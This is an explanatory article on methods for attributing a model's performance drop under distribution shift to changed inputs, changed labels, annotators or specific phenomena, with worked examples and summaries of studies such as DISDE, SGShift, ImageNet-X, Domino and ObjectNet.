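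The team could remove usernames and datelines before training the domain classifier, since they shouldn't affect the label. It is less clear whether most other features of a text affect it. Leaving one out increases the overlap between the domains but may make a change in inputs look like a change in labels. It is therefore worth running the split with several sets of features and checking whether the largest term stays the same.

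Many labels can also change while the relation term stays near zero, because the term measures only the net effect on one model's score. If new labels turn 50 right answers into wrong ones and 50 wrong answers into right ones, the term is zero even though 100 labels have changed.

### Dividing the drop among causes

DISDE has only two kinds of change to choose from. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, divide the drop more finely with the help of a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. In a hospital, age might affect vital signs, and both might affect the risk of death. The joint distribution is then a product of one factor per variable:

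p(age) · p(vital signs | age) · p(death | age, vital signs)

Any of these factors may differ between two hospitals. Zhang and colleagues estimate how the score would change if only some of them switched from source to target. The effect of one factor depends on which others have already switched, so they average its effect over all possible orders. This average is the Shapley value, originally used in game theory to divide a joint profit among partners. The averages add up to the whole drop, and a factor that hasn't changed gets zero.

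The two factors, p(x) and p(y | x), can be changed in two orders. In the example with formal and informal texts, the change in p(y | x) accounts for 9 points of the drop if it comes last and 6 if it comes first, so its Shapley value is 7.5. The change in p(x) accounts for 15 points if it comes first and 18 if it comes last, so its Shapley value is 16.5. DISDE gives the same totals here, but only because the shared distribution lies exactly halfway between the news and forum mixes. In general, the Shapley value averages the label change over all inputs from both datasets, including those that are common in only one.

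Zhang and colleagues' method needs more overlap than DISDE because it weights source examples by q(x)/p(x), which requires that everything in the target can also occur in the source. These weights have no upper limit. If a kind of text is 100 times as common on the forum as in the news, each news article of that kind counts 100 times. DISDE's weights stay bounded because it leaves such texts out of the comparison of labels and counts them under newer inputs.

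The method also depends on the direction of the arrows in the causal graph. Zhang and colleagues show with a small model that the same drop can need different explanations. In one case x causes y and the distribution of x changes, and in the other y causes x and the distribution of y changes, but the loss rises by the same amount in both. In the pneumonia detector example, if the disease determines the X-ray, only the frequency of pneumonia has changed in January, so the method attributes the whole drop to that change. With the arrow reversed, both p(x) and p(y | x) have changed, since the chance that a certain shadow means pneumonia rose from 2% to 51%. The method would then attribute part of the drop to changed labels, even though doctors diagnose exactly as before. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues where only one factor had changed, using the wrong graph also split the drop between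 two factors. The direction of an arrow generally can't be determined from the data alone, so the analyst has to know how the data came about.

Zhang and colleagues applied the method to a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, trained on hospitals in the Midwest and tested on 250 patients from the South. They had deliberately removed many older patients from the training data. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, rose by 0.0366, and the method attributed 29.5% of this rise to age. Adding older patients from the Midwest to the training data reduced the gap by 36.6% and worked better than retraining with the few Southern patients. This confirms that age mattered, but the true causes of the other 70% were unknown, so the method's explanation of that part could not be checked.

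Zhang and colleagues also studied a model that detects tumours in tissue images from five hospitals. The method attributed most of the performance drop to the images and little to the labels. They treated the image as a cause of the label, because pathologists assign the label by looking at the image. Someone who argued that the tumour determines what the tissue looks like would reverse the causal direction and divide the drop between different factors.

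### When the annotator changes

In medical images, labels often change because the annotator changes. Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts*, extended the Shapley method to segmentation, where a model marks the area of each lesion. They used brain scans of 53 people with multiple sclerosis from four centres, with lesions outlined by seven annotators. In one experiment, they trained on one annotator's outlines and tested on another's. In the other, they trained on scans from three centres and tested on scans from the fourth. They measured overlap between outlines with the Dice score, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of both areas. The table shows how much of the fall in this score they assigned to each factor.

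| What changed | Assigned to the scans (%) | Assigned to the annotation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator | 1.6 ± 7.1 | 7.4 ± 8.9 |
| Centre | 6.5 ± 9.1 | 2.6 ± 5.8 |

In each experiment, the larger share went to the factor it was designed to change. This pattern is plausible, but each spread is larger than its average, so the result for a single pair of annotators could be quite different. If changing the annotator changed nothing else, the scans' share should have been zero, but it wasn't. Gordaliza and colleagues suspect that the annotators labelled different sets of patients or changed their habits over time, and they call for tests on artificial data with a known answer.

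If different annotators labeled the two test sets, a drop in performance may reflect only their disagreement. For example, if one annotator draws loose outlines around lesions and another draws tight ones, a model that has learned the first style will score lower against the second annotator's outlines, and so would the first annotator. The Shapley value or DISDE can attribute the drop to the labels, but neither can show which annotator is right.

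### Finding the features behind a changed relation

Once a team knows that the relation has changed, it still has to find out where. Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2026), in *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*, present SGShift, a method for tabular data, meaning rows of records with named columns. An obvious approach is to train one model on each dataset and compare their predictions. But both models make errors, and the difference between them contains the errors of both. SGShift keeps the source model fixed and learns only a correction to it from the target data:

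corrected prediction = h(x) + δ₁x₁ + δ₂x₂ + … + δₖxₖ

Here h(x) is the source model's output, on a log-odds scale if the outcome is yes or no, and x₁ to xₖ are the features. The method chooses the δ values that minimise the loss on the target data plus a penalty, λ(|δ₁| + … + |δₖ|). The penalty pushes most δ values to exactly zero, and the features whose δ values remain non-zero are possible causes of the performance drop.

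Correlated features can still be selected by chance. A stricter version, SGShift-K, therefore adds an artificial copy of each feature, called a knockoff, which has the same correlations with the other features but no information of its own about the outcome. SGShift-K selects a feature only if it contributes clearly more than its knockoff.

Lyu and colleagues tested this on three medical datasets in which they had deliberately changed the effect of a few features. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a method ranks a changed feature above an unchanged one (0.5 is chance). SGShift-K reached 0.86 to 0.99, compared with 0.64 to 0.83 for methods that train two separate models. On one dataset it found more than half of the changed features with 100 target examples and over 85% with 500, while wrongly flagging 5% of the unchanged ones.

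Lyu and colleagues then turned to the natural differences in the same datasets. A correction with fewer than a third of the features recovered 90% of the lost performance. Reweighting the source data to match the target's inputs recovered at most 15%, so they conclude that changed inputs alone can't explain the drops. That conclusion is reasonable but not certain, because they also suspect that the samples were too small for reweighting to work well.

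In data on COVID-19 patients, the top feature was respiratory failure, which became a weaker sign of hospitalisation after the Omicron variant appeared. This fits medical findings that Omicron affects the lungs less. The evidence is thinner for lupus. A model trained on 149 Europeans did worse on 107 Asians, and SGShift-K selected six of 1,000 genes. Lyu and colleagues found plausible links between these genes and ancestry, but looked for them after the selection, and they point out that the method doesn't identify biological causes.

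A correction can also repair errors that have nothing to do with changed labels. If the source model never saw patients over 80, its predictions for them may be poor, and a correction for age would help even if age affects the outcome in the same way everywhere. *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (2026) warns about this problem in methods that test a model outside the range of its training data. Its alternative compares the datasets without using the model under study. Let Z be the dataset an example came from, and I the mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. Then

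I(Z; X, Y) = I(Z; X) + I(Z; Y | X)

The first term on the right is how well the input alone reveals the dataset, and the second is how much the label adds to that. If the label adds nothing, the relation between input and label is the same in both datasets wherever their inputs overlap. This check avoids mistaking a weak model for a changed relation, but it doesn't measure how many points of the performance drop the change causes.

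### Which kind of change is more common

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, applied DISDE to 169 pairs of tabular datasets, mostly the same kind of census or traffic records from different places. In 87.2% of the pairs where accuracy fell by more than 8 points, the changed relation between inputs and labels accounted for more than half of the drop (the paper's introduction gives 80%). The table shows seven pairs they selected to cover a wide range.

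| Prediction | Source and target | Drop in points | Share from changed relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi ride of 30 minutes or more | New York City to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Income above $50,000 | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Moved house in the past year | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Severe traffic accident | California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
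| Public health insurance | New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
| Income above $50,000 | Younger to older Californians (constructed) | 11.2 | 0% |

Liu and colleagues suspect that missing columns are the main reason. The income records have only nine columns, and two people who match on all nine can still have different prospects in California and Puerto Rico. In *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, another version of the same study, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that the relation differed most for college-educated people in jobs such as management and education, which suggested that language might matter. Adding a column for English proficiency greatly reduced the loss from the changed relation in Puerto Rico but made no significant difference in South Dakota, so the same source model can need different extra columns for different targets.

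In *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined census data for 7,650 pairs of US states and again found mainly changes in the relation between inputs and labels. They also tested one of the remedies, further training on labelled target examples. On the health insurance task, 32 such examples raised F1 by 1.2 points on average, but by 5.4 points on the 500 pairs where the relation had changed most. This would be expected if new labels matter most when the old ones no longer apply.

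*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) reports that performance drops in 15 tabular tasks were closely related to changes in label frequencies. This is compatible with the 87% figure because, as with pneumonia, a change in how common a label is usually changes p(y | x) as well, and DISDE counts this as a changed relation. The 87% also comes from one type of comparison, between places and with few columns, so it isn't a general rate for tabular data.

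For text and images, Liu and colleagues expect changed inputs to prevail unless labelling noise is severe, because the words or pixels usually contain most of what an annotator needs. Zeng and colleagues expect the same in computer vision because people label images consistently, and *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) repeats the contrast with tabular data. These are expectations, whereas the claim about tabular data rests on a count. The tissue images and the satellite model with standard training fit them, but the brain scans and SICK don't. SICK defines contradiction more narrowly than SNLI, so some answers that are correct in SNLI are wrong in SICK.

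The difference seems to come from who did the labelling. The argument from words and pixels holds only if everyone who sees the same input gives it the same label, which is more likely within one project than between two. The team with the news classifier can check this by having its news readers label a few hundred forum posts without seeing the existing labels. If the two sets of labels mostly agree, different labelling standards can explain few of the errors, and the team should look for the cause in the posts.

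## Counting which phenomena the errors fall on

If the news readers mostly agree with the forum's labels, the team can ask what the misclassified posts have in common. Reading through the errors is a natural start, but it can't explain a drop by itself. A phenomenon contributes to a drop only if its frequency or its difficulty differs between the two test sets, and a pile of wrong answers from one of them shows neither. The team needs to count right answers too, and to count in both sets:

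1. List the candidate phenomena before looking at any errors.
2. Label the items in both test sets for each phenomenon, without seeing the model's answers.
3. Compare how often each phenomenon occurs in the two sets.
4. Compare the model's accuracy on items with and without the phenomenon.
5. Turn the frequencies and accuracies into a share of the drop.

### From counts to points

In an invented example, an inference model trained on sentence pairs from photo captions gets 90% of 2,000 in-domain pairs right. On 200 pairs from another source, it gets 144 right, or 72%. Captions describe what is in a picture, not what is missing, and none of the in-domain premises contains a negation, but 30 of the premises from the other source do.

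| Out-of-domain pairs | Number | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With negation | 30 | 12 | 40.0% |
| Without negation | 170 | 132 | 77.6% |
| All | 200 | 144 | 72.0% |

If the 30 negated pairs had been as easy as the rest, the model would have scored 77.6% on the whole set. Negation therefore accounts for 5.6 of the 18 points, and 12.4 remain. With f for the frequency of the phenomenon, a₁ for the accuracy on items that have it and a₀ for the accuracy on the others,

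contribution = f · (a₀ − a₁) = 0.15 × (77.6 − 40.0) = 5.6 points

If the phenomenon also occurs in-domain, only the change in its frequency counts:

contribution = (f_out − f_in) · (a₀ − a₁)

The rest of the drop comes from lower accuracy on items of the same kind. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, trace this arithmetic to demography. In 1955 Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to split the difference between two populations' death rates into a part due to differences in make-up, such as one having more old people, and a part due to different death rates among people of the same age, sex and race.

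When a phenomenon occurs in both test sets, a₀ − a₁ has two values, which can have opposite signs. Suppose 10% of the in-domain pairs and 30% of the out-of-domain pairs contain negation. In-domain, negation is a clue that a pair is a contradiction, so the model gets 95% of the negated pairs right and 89% of the others. Out-of-domain, it gets 60% and 75%. The extra negation would raise the score by 1.2 points if we use the in-domain accuracies, but lower it by 3 points if we use the out-of-domain ones. Kitagawa's two-part method averages these estimates, which gives a drop of 0.9 points and hides the difference between them. Her three-part version shows that difference as a separate interaction term, here 4.2 points, which arises because negation became both more common and harder.

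Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, found such reversals when they compared the death rates of men and women in intensive care, using 139 subsets of one hospital dataset. The choice of reference group reversed the sign of at least one part of the split in 27 subsets with linear regression and in 76 with TabPFN, a pretrained neural network. Only 2 of the 27 and 19 of the 76 were statistically significant at the 5% level, so most of these reversals could be noise. Still, Quintero and colleagues recommend always reporting both versions. The example with 30 negated pairs has only one version, because the in-domain set has no negated pairs on which to measure accuracy.

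### Frequent errors and rare disasters

A feature shared by half of the errors may explain none of the drop. Suppose 100 of the 200 out-of-domain pairs mention a person, and 28 of the model's 56 errors are on those pairs. Accuracy is then 72% whether or not a pair mentions a person, so mentioning a person contributes nothing to the drop. A phenomenon can also be hard without causing a drop. If a fifth of the pairs in each test set need arithmetic, and the model gets 60% of these right in both sets, arithmetic lowers both scores by the same amount.

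Published error analyses often leave out the counts needed to explain a drop in performance. *EvEntS ReaLM* (2022), a study of how well language models predict what an event changes about the things involved, sorted the two best models' wrong answers into types to find the cause of low out-of-domain scores. In almost half of the errors, the model wrongly predicted that nothing had changed. Without the same count for in-domain answers, we can't tell whether this type of error caused the drop or was the models' usual mistake. The analysis was more conclusive about errors that came from the crowdsourced labels rather than the models, which made the gap look wider than it was.

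The reverse mistake is to blame a rare phenomenon for the drop because the model does terribly on it. If 4 of the 200 pairs contain a double negation and the model gets all 4 wrong, they lower its accuracy by 1.5 points, from 73.5% on the other 196 pairs to 72% overall. A phenomenon can lower accuracy by at most its frequency times the accuracy on the remaining items.

A large ratio between frequencies can mislead in the same way. *Grammatical Error Correction in Low Error Density Domains* (2020) reports that spelling errors are 38 times as common in one collection of text as in another. A rise from 0.1% to 3.8% of items would be 38-fold, but could lower a model's score by at most 3.7 points. Here, spelling errors were rarer in the new collection, which can also lower a score if they are easier to correct than other errors.

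### Phenomena that occur together

Some of the 5.6 points attributed to negation may be due to sentence length, since negated sentences are often longer and the model may do worse on longer sentences. The next table splits the same 200 pairs by whether the premise has more than 20 words.

| | Long premise | Short premise |
|---|---|---|
| With negation | 8 of 25 right (32%) | 4 of 5 right (80%) |
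| Without negation | 24 of 50 right (48%) | 108 of 120 right (90%) |

Stratification means comparing pairs with and without negation only within the same length group. If the model were as accurate on negated pairs as on other pairs of the same length, it would get 12 of the 25 long ones and 4.5 of the five short ones right. That is 16.5 right answers, compared with the 12 it actually got, so negation now accounts for 2.25 points of the drop. More than half of the drop originally attributed to negation came from sentence length.

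The table also shows why shares computed separately don't add up to the whole drop. Suppose the captions include no long premises. By the simple formula, length then accounts for 17.6 points, because accuracy is 42.7% on the 75 long pairs and 89.6% on the short ones. Adding the 5.6 points for negation gives 23.2, which is more than the whole drop because the 25 pairs with both properties are counted twice. Shapley values would make the shares add up, but only by using a convention to divide the overlap.

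Regression handles several phenomena at once. For each pair, the outcome is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the regression fits

outcome = α + β₁ · negation + β₂ · long premise

where each phenomenon is 1 if present and 0 if absent. On the 200 pairs, β₁ is −14.7 points and β₂ is −42.6. *Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* (2025) gives the standard formula for dividing a difference by variable, which multiplies each variable's change in frequency by its coefficient. Here this makes 2.2 points for negation and 16.0 for length. Their sum is 0.2 points more than the drop, because the regression assumes that negation costs the same in long and short premises. With a separate indicator for each of the four cells in the table, the regression would match Kitagawa's arithmetic exactly, as Oaxaca and Sierminska show.

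Both remedies are partial. The cell for short negated premises has only five pairs, so one different answer changes its accuracy by 20 points, and adding a third phenomenon would split the four cells into eight. Neither method corrects for anything the team didn't label. Correcting for length can also be wrong, because negation can make a sentence longer. If a writer negates a sentence by putting "it is not the case that" in front of it, the negation adds six words, and some of the difficulty that seems to come from length is due to negation. To separate the effects of length and negation, the team would have to rewrite sentences and test the model again.

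The balance of correct answers within a slice can also make its score misleading. *JCoLA* (2023), a collection of Japanese sentences labelled as acceptable or unacceptable, reports out-of-domain scores for each grammatical phenomenon. Models did relatively well on binding, which concerns what words like "himself" can refer to. The study suggests that this may be because 93.1% of the binding sentences are acceptable, compared with 73.2% of the whole set. But it scored models with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which gives no credit for always choosing the same answer. Label balance is therefore a weaker explanation here than it would be for accuracy, where a model that accepted every sentence would score 93.1% on binding.

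### Labels chosen after seeing the errors

Suppose 20 forum posts are ironic, and the classifier gets 10 of them right. Someone who reads the errors closely but skims the correct answers finds all 10 ironic posts among the errors and only five among the correct answers. Accuracy on irony then appears to be 33% instead of 50%. Mixing right and wrong items together and hiding the model's answers prevents this.

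Testing many phenomena and reporting the one with the biggest difference can mislead, because some differences will be large by chance. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) presents a procedure called JANUS that tries to allow for this. The user fixes a list of yes/no properties in advance and splits the test items into two parts. In one part, JANUS compares the error rates with and without each property. It then repeats the comparison many times with the yes/no labels shuffled among the items, to show how large a difference chance alone can produce. A property that stands out must also show a difference of at least ten points, in the same direction, in the other part.

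JANUS was tested on 160 questions that required Claude Haiku 4.5 to find a project's code in a set of linked tables. The error rate was 65% when the path from the project to its code took three lookups and 7.5% when it took one. JANUS confirmed six patterns, but five involved these longer paths, so listing six findings would have overstated how many problems the model had.

JANUS confirmed nothing on samples of 150 and 115 questions from two public benchmarks. This is weak evidence that there was nothing to find, since it confirmed a true difference of 15 points in fewer than 10% of simulations with samples of this size. It also produced false findings, confirming at least one property in 8.5% of simulations with 41 properties and no real pattern. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard correction for testing many hypotheses, did so in 1.4% of simulations when combined with the same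 check on the second part. The fixed list and the second set of items seem to matter more than the shuffled labels.

### Negation in eight language datasets

Hossain, Chinnappa and Blanco (2022), in *An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora*, carried out much of this procedure for negation. They trained a program to detect negation, including prefixes as in "impossible", and ran it on eight datasets. In seven of them, 0.8% to 16% of sentences contained a negation, compared with 23% to 30% in online reviews, conversations and books. If a model is trained on one of these seven, almost any other text it is tested on will therefore contain more negation than its training data.

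That difference in frequency matters only if negation is hard. Hossain and colleagues trained RoBERTa on each dataset and scored it on held-out examples with and without negation. They also read the negated examples and called a negation important if removing it would change the correct answer. In a film review, dropping the "not" from "not the ultimate gangster movie" turns criticism into praise, but a review containing the phrase "unrelenting wretchedness" stays negative without the "un-". The table gives F1 scores for four datasets. Its last column gives the number of important negations, estimated from the published percentages.

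| Dataset | No negation | Any negation | Unimportant negation | Important negation | Important cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 101 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 97 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 26 |
| QNLI (does a text answer a question?) | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 20 |

Negation hardly affects scores in three of the four datasets when all negations are counted. But scores are 9 to 25 points lower when the negation is important than when it is unimportant. The two largest gaps are based on only 20 to 26 examples, so the gaps of 9 points for SST-2 and 15 for CommonsenseQA are more reliable. Counting all negations together hides the problem because nearly all the negations in QQP and QNLI are unimportant. The score can fall on a new source with the same share of negated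 sentences if more of the negations are important.

Hossain and colleagues tested each model only on its own dataset, so they did not measure a drop between sources. Combining their scores with how often each phenomenon occurs in a second dataset could give only a rough forecast, because neither the accounting formula nor DISDE works directly with F1.

### Sixteen factors in ImageNet

For *ImageNet-X* (Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2022), trained annotators labeled all 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures and 12,000 training pictures. An annotator saw each picture next to three typical ones of its class and ticked which of 16 factors made it different, such as pose, background, lighting, texture or an object blocking the view. The annotator also described the main difference, and the researchers used this description to pick one top factor per picture.

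They then computed an error ratio for each factor:

error ratio = error rate on pictures with the factor / error rate on all pictures

This ratio also equals the factor's share of the errors divided by its share of all pictures, so a factor that is common among the errors only because it is common everywhere gets a ratio of 1. Annotators ticked pose and background for about 80% of pictures. Models generally did well on pictures where one of these two was the main difference, although anyone who looked only at the misclassified pictures would probably have blamed them. For a Vision Transformer with 84% accuracy, the worst factors were texture, occlusion and subcategory (an unusual breed or type), with ratios of 2.02 to 2.11, so its error rate on such pictures was 32% to 34%, compared with 16% overall. Across 2,200 models, architecture and training method made little difference to which factors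 were worst.

These ratios show which pictures are hard, but they don't explain why accuracy drops on another dataset, because the training and validation pictures have similar mixes of factors and the study has no labels for a second test set such as ImageNet-V2. By the formula, if a new test set had ten more occluded pictures in every hundred and nothing else changed, the Vision Transformer would lose about 2 points. For occlusion alone to cause an 11-point drop, more than half of the pictures would have to change from ordinary to occluded.

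A factor's error ratio can also depend on which classes it occurs in. Pose varies more among dogs than among other classes, so a low error ratio for pose could partly mean that models classify dogs well. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues therefore repeated the count within 17 broad groups of classes. Occlusion was among the Vision Transformer's worst factors for ships and snakes, but not for clothing and household goods. They also found that ImageNet's original labels are least accurate for the factors on which the best models do worst, so some answers counted as errors may be correct. The typical pictures were those that an older network, ResNet-50, had classified most confidently. A picture that differs from them is therefore by definition unlike the pictures a network classifies easily, although 115 better models also got 99.4% of the typical pictures right.

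### Algorithms that search for slices

Counting errors by phenomenon can reveal problems only with the phenomena already on the list. Slice discovery methods instead search for groups of examples that share a property and have a high error rate. Early methods needed a table of known attributes (*BehaviorBox*, 2025) and could find only groups that those attributes described.

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) groups errors in images and other data that have class labels but no slice labels. It uses a model such as CLIP to turn each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar images. It then groups images that have similar embeddings, the same correct label and the same kind of wrong answer. Because CLIP also turns text into embeddings, Domino can name a group by subtracting the class's average embedding from the group's average and picking the phrase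 whose embedding is closest to the result.

To test Domino, the researchers built 1,235 cases with a known weak slice. Some slices were rare in training, some lacked a feature that usually went with the label, and some had many wrong labels. Domino found 36% of the slices, while earlier methods found at most 23%. On natural images, its first choice of name was correct for 35% to 41% of the slices, depending on the type of slice.

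Most tests of this kind use only the ten examples that a method ranks as most typical of a slice, which is too few for counting. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, also measured how much of the whole discovered group belonged to the known slice. They compared several methods with their own, which works only on concept bottleneck models. These models first predict named properties, such as wing colour, and then derive the class from them. The table gives both percentages for models of this type.

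| Method | Birds: top ten / whole group | Faces: top ten / whole group | Cats and dogs: top ten / whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 62 / 24 | 64 / 53 | 86 / 40 |
| GEORGE | 18 / 8 | 41 / 15 | 84 / 72 |
| HiBug2 | 25 / 25 | 40 / 39 | 50 / 44 |
| Spotlight | 0 / 4 | 10 / 9 | 13 / 11 |
| CB-SLICE | 83 / 76 | 84 / 66 | 91 / 86 |

Domino's bird groups look convincing from their top ten pictures, but three quarters of their members don't belong to the known slice, so any frequency or accuracy computed from them would be badly off. CB-SLICE does better, but it needs labels for the named properties. It also forms its groups only from errors, so someone still has to count the correct answers with the same property. *GH-ESD* (2025) notes that a method may split one known slice into several groups or merge several slices into one group, so the share of slices it recovers depends on the rule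 for matching groups to slices.

### What people and language models call a slice

A group is useful only if someone can describe it correctly. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed groups of COCO photographs to 15 computer science students and asked them to describe where an object detector failed. The researchers then collected new photographs matching each description, and counted the description as correct if the detector's accuracy on them was at least 20 points below its average for that object. They could check 136 descriptions.

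| Photographs shown | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| Groups from PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Groups from Domino | 73% |

Only Domino's groups did significantly better than randomly chosen errors. Neat-looking groups were no more reliable than messy ones. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of a group's 20 photographs were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of Domino and PlaneSpot groups. Johnson and colleagues suspect that the algorithms pick out only the failures from a larger set of similar photographs. For example, an algorithm might group the few photographs of broccoli on pizza that the detector missed, even if the detector recognises most broccoli on pizza. Students also interpreted the groups differently, and all three who saw a group gave equivalent descriptions only a quarter of the time.

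Newer methods rely more on language models to describe errors. In *LADDER* (2024), a language model reads captions or radiology reports linked to a classifier's errors and proposes hypotheses, which the method then tests on the images. In *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026), which covers text, a language model describes each wrong answer, builds a list of error types from the descriptions and assigns every error to a type, across 83 models and 35 datasets. This produces a list of candidates far faster than a person could. But it sorts only the failures, so by itself, like the manual error analyses, it can't show how often the tested models succeed on similar items.

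The names can also be wrong. For one group of misclassified photographs of women, Konforti and colleagues report that Domino gave the explanation "man" and another method, Bias-to-Text, gave "native". *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a limited number of examples labelled by people to find the rest of an error group in toxicity classification.

All these methods look for low accuracy, but the team with the news classifier wants to know where accuracy fell. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* presents SHIFT, which tests for this directly in tables of named variables. The user first sets a minimum group size and a minimum drop in accuracy. SHIFT then tests whether any group of at least that size has a larger drop between the two datasets, with separate tests for changed inputs and for a changed relation between inputs and labels. If there is such a group,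 SHIFT tests whether a change in just a few variables could explain the drop, and keeps every explanation it can't reject. It can reject very few when there is little data, so a long list of remaining explanations may only mean that the sample was small.

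## Testing a suspected cause by changing the data

Error counts can show that a model fails more often on negated sentences, but not that negation causes the failures, because the team can correct only for differences it has labelled. An experiment avoids this problem by changing only the suspected cause. The team can change the test items to see whether a phenomenon causes errors in the existing model, or change the training data to see whether other examples would have prevented those errors.

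### One changed word

A minimal pair is two test items that differ in only one respect. For example, the premise "The shop on the corner is open today" entails the hypothesis "The shop is open". If the premise becomes "The shop on the corner is not open today", the correct answer changes from entailment to contradiction. The topic and the other words stay the same, so a model that gets only the first version right must be failing because of the edit.

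But the edit also changes the correct answer, so the model may have failed because it handles contradictions poorly in general. Two more versions help distinguish these explanations. The table shows how two imaginary models with different faults would answer.

| "The shop on the corner is … today" | Correct answer | Model that ignores "not" | Model that treats "not" as a sign of contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
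| open | entailment | entailment | entailment |
| not open | contradiction | entailment | contradiction |
| closed | contradiction | contradiction | contradiction |
| not closed | entailment | contradiction | contradiction |

The model in the last column gets the original pair right without understanding negation, and only the "not closed" version shows this failure. Such a model is quite plausible, since negation is a sign of contradiction in crowdsourced inference data.

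*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) defines a contrast set for an item x as any sample of items x′ whose distance from x is below some small limit, together with their correct labels. A model is consistent on a contrast set only if it gets every item right. The two imaginary models have accuracies of 50% and 75%, but neither is consistent. A model that gets 90% of all items right, with its errors scattered at random, would be consistent on only about 66% (0.9⁴) of sets of four, so a consistency score shouldn't be read as an ordinary accuracy.

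Edits that change the correct answer can reveal errors that other edits miss. In *Is My Model Using the Right Evidence?*, Gupta, Bhat and colleagues (2021) edited hypotheses about Wikipedia tables. One table gives 29 March 1979 as the release date of the album *Breakfast in America*, so "released at the end of 1979" is a contradiction, and replacing "end" with "start" turns it into an entailment. A RoBERTa model got 68.9% of the original hypotheses right and 69.6% of the edited hypotheses whose answer stayed the same, but only 51.5% of those whose answer changed. It often kept its old answer when it should have changed it.

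A phenomenon's share of a drop is the effect measured by editing multiplied by the phenomenon's frequency. Suppose that, in the earlier example with 30 negated pairs out of 200, rewriting those pairs without negation raised accuracy on them from 40% to 55%. That is a 15-point gain on 15% of the pairs, so negation would account for 2.25 of the 18 points lost.

### Photographs in random poses

Photographs are harder to edit convincingly, so for *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) had people take new ones. Almost 6,000 online workers photographed household objects in their homes. For each picture, a phone app specified one of four rooms, one of three camera angles and one of 50 rotations for the object, and drew a box on the screen to show the pose. The test set has 50,000 pictures in 313 classes, 113 of which also occur in ImageNet.

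The app chose the settings at random, so a chair lying on its side in a kitchen should not differ systematically from an upright one in a bedroom, except in the ways the app dictated. Random assignment therefore isolates the effect of the settings across a large collection, roughly as a minimal pair does for one item. The randomization is imperfect here because the team discarded almost half the pictures and some objects are hard to balance in odd positions.

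Six networks published between 2012 and 2018 scored 40 to 45 points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet pictures of the same classes. People asked which objects a picture contained were right about 95% of the time. Barbu and colleagues compared ResNet-152's accuracy under the best and worst settings of each factor, and found a gap of 15 points for rooms, 15 for camera angles and 20 for rotations. They concluded that these factors explain much of the drop, since accuracy mostly recovers on pictures with only the favourable settings.

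The gaps are weaker evidence than they look, because Barbu and colleagues ranked the settings separately within each class before averaging. Suppose a class has 160 pictures, 40 from each of four rooms, and the room makes no difference. At ResNet-152's overall accuracy of 29%, chance alone would put the best and worst rooms about 15 points apart, as much as the published gap. For the three camera angles, chance would produce a gap of about 10 points. Ranking the settings on half of the pictures and measuring the gap on the other half would have avoided this inflation.

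ObjectNet also differs from ImageNet in ways the app did not control. Borji (2021), in *Contemplating real-world object classification*, objected that its pictures often show several objects, while ImageNet pictures usually show one from close up. He drew a box around the labelled object in all 18,574 pictures from the shared classes and tested the networks on only what was inside. This recovered 10 to 15 points of accuracy relative to the published scores, and 20 to 30 relative to the lower scores his own code gave on the uncropped pictures. Bananas improved especially sharply, from 27% to 70%. Borji also found wrong labels and classes that are easy to confuse, such as padlocks and combination locks, but did not estimate how many points they cost. Even with generous assumptions about cropping, he expected a gap of at least 15 points to remain.

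The gap has since become much smaller. *DINOv3* (2025) reports results for simple classifiers trained on ImageNet, using image features that large models had learned from much bigger collections. The best three scored 88% to 89% on ImageNet and 79% to 80% on ObjectNet, a drop of 9 to 11 points, compared with 21 for the older DINOv2. The largest model in *Perception Encoder* (2025), which matches pictures to class names without training on ImageNet's labels, scored higher on ObjectNet (88.2%) than on ImageNet (85.4%). But on ObjectNet it had to choose among only 113 classes instead of a thousand, and with all 313 ObjectNet classes it scored 79.0%. The ImageNet scores in both papers cover all thousand classes, so both comparisons are less clean than the original one. A newer model in *MoE-ViE* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) performs about as well as that Perception Encoder model, which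 is 1.7 times its size.

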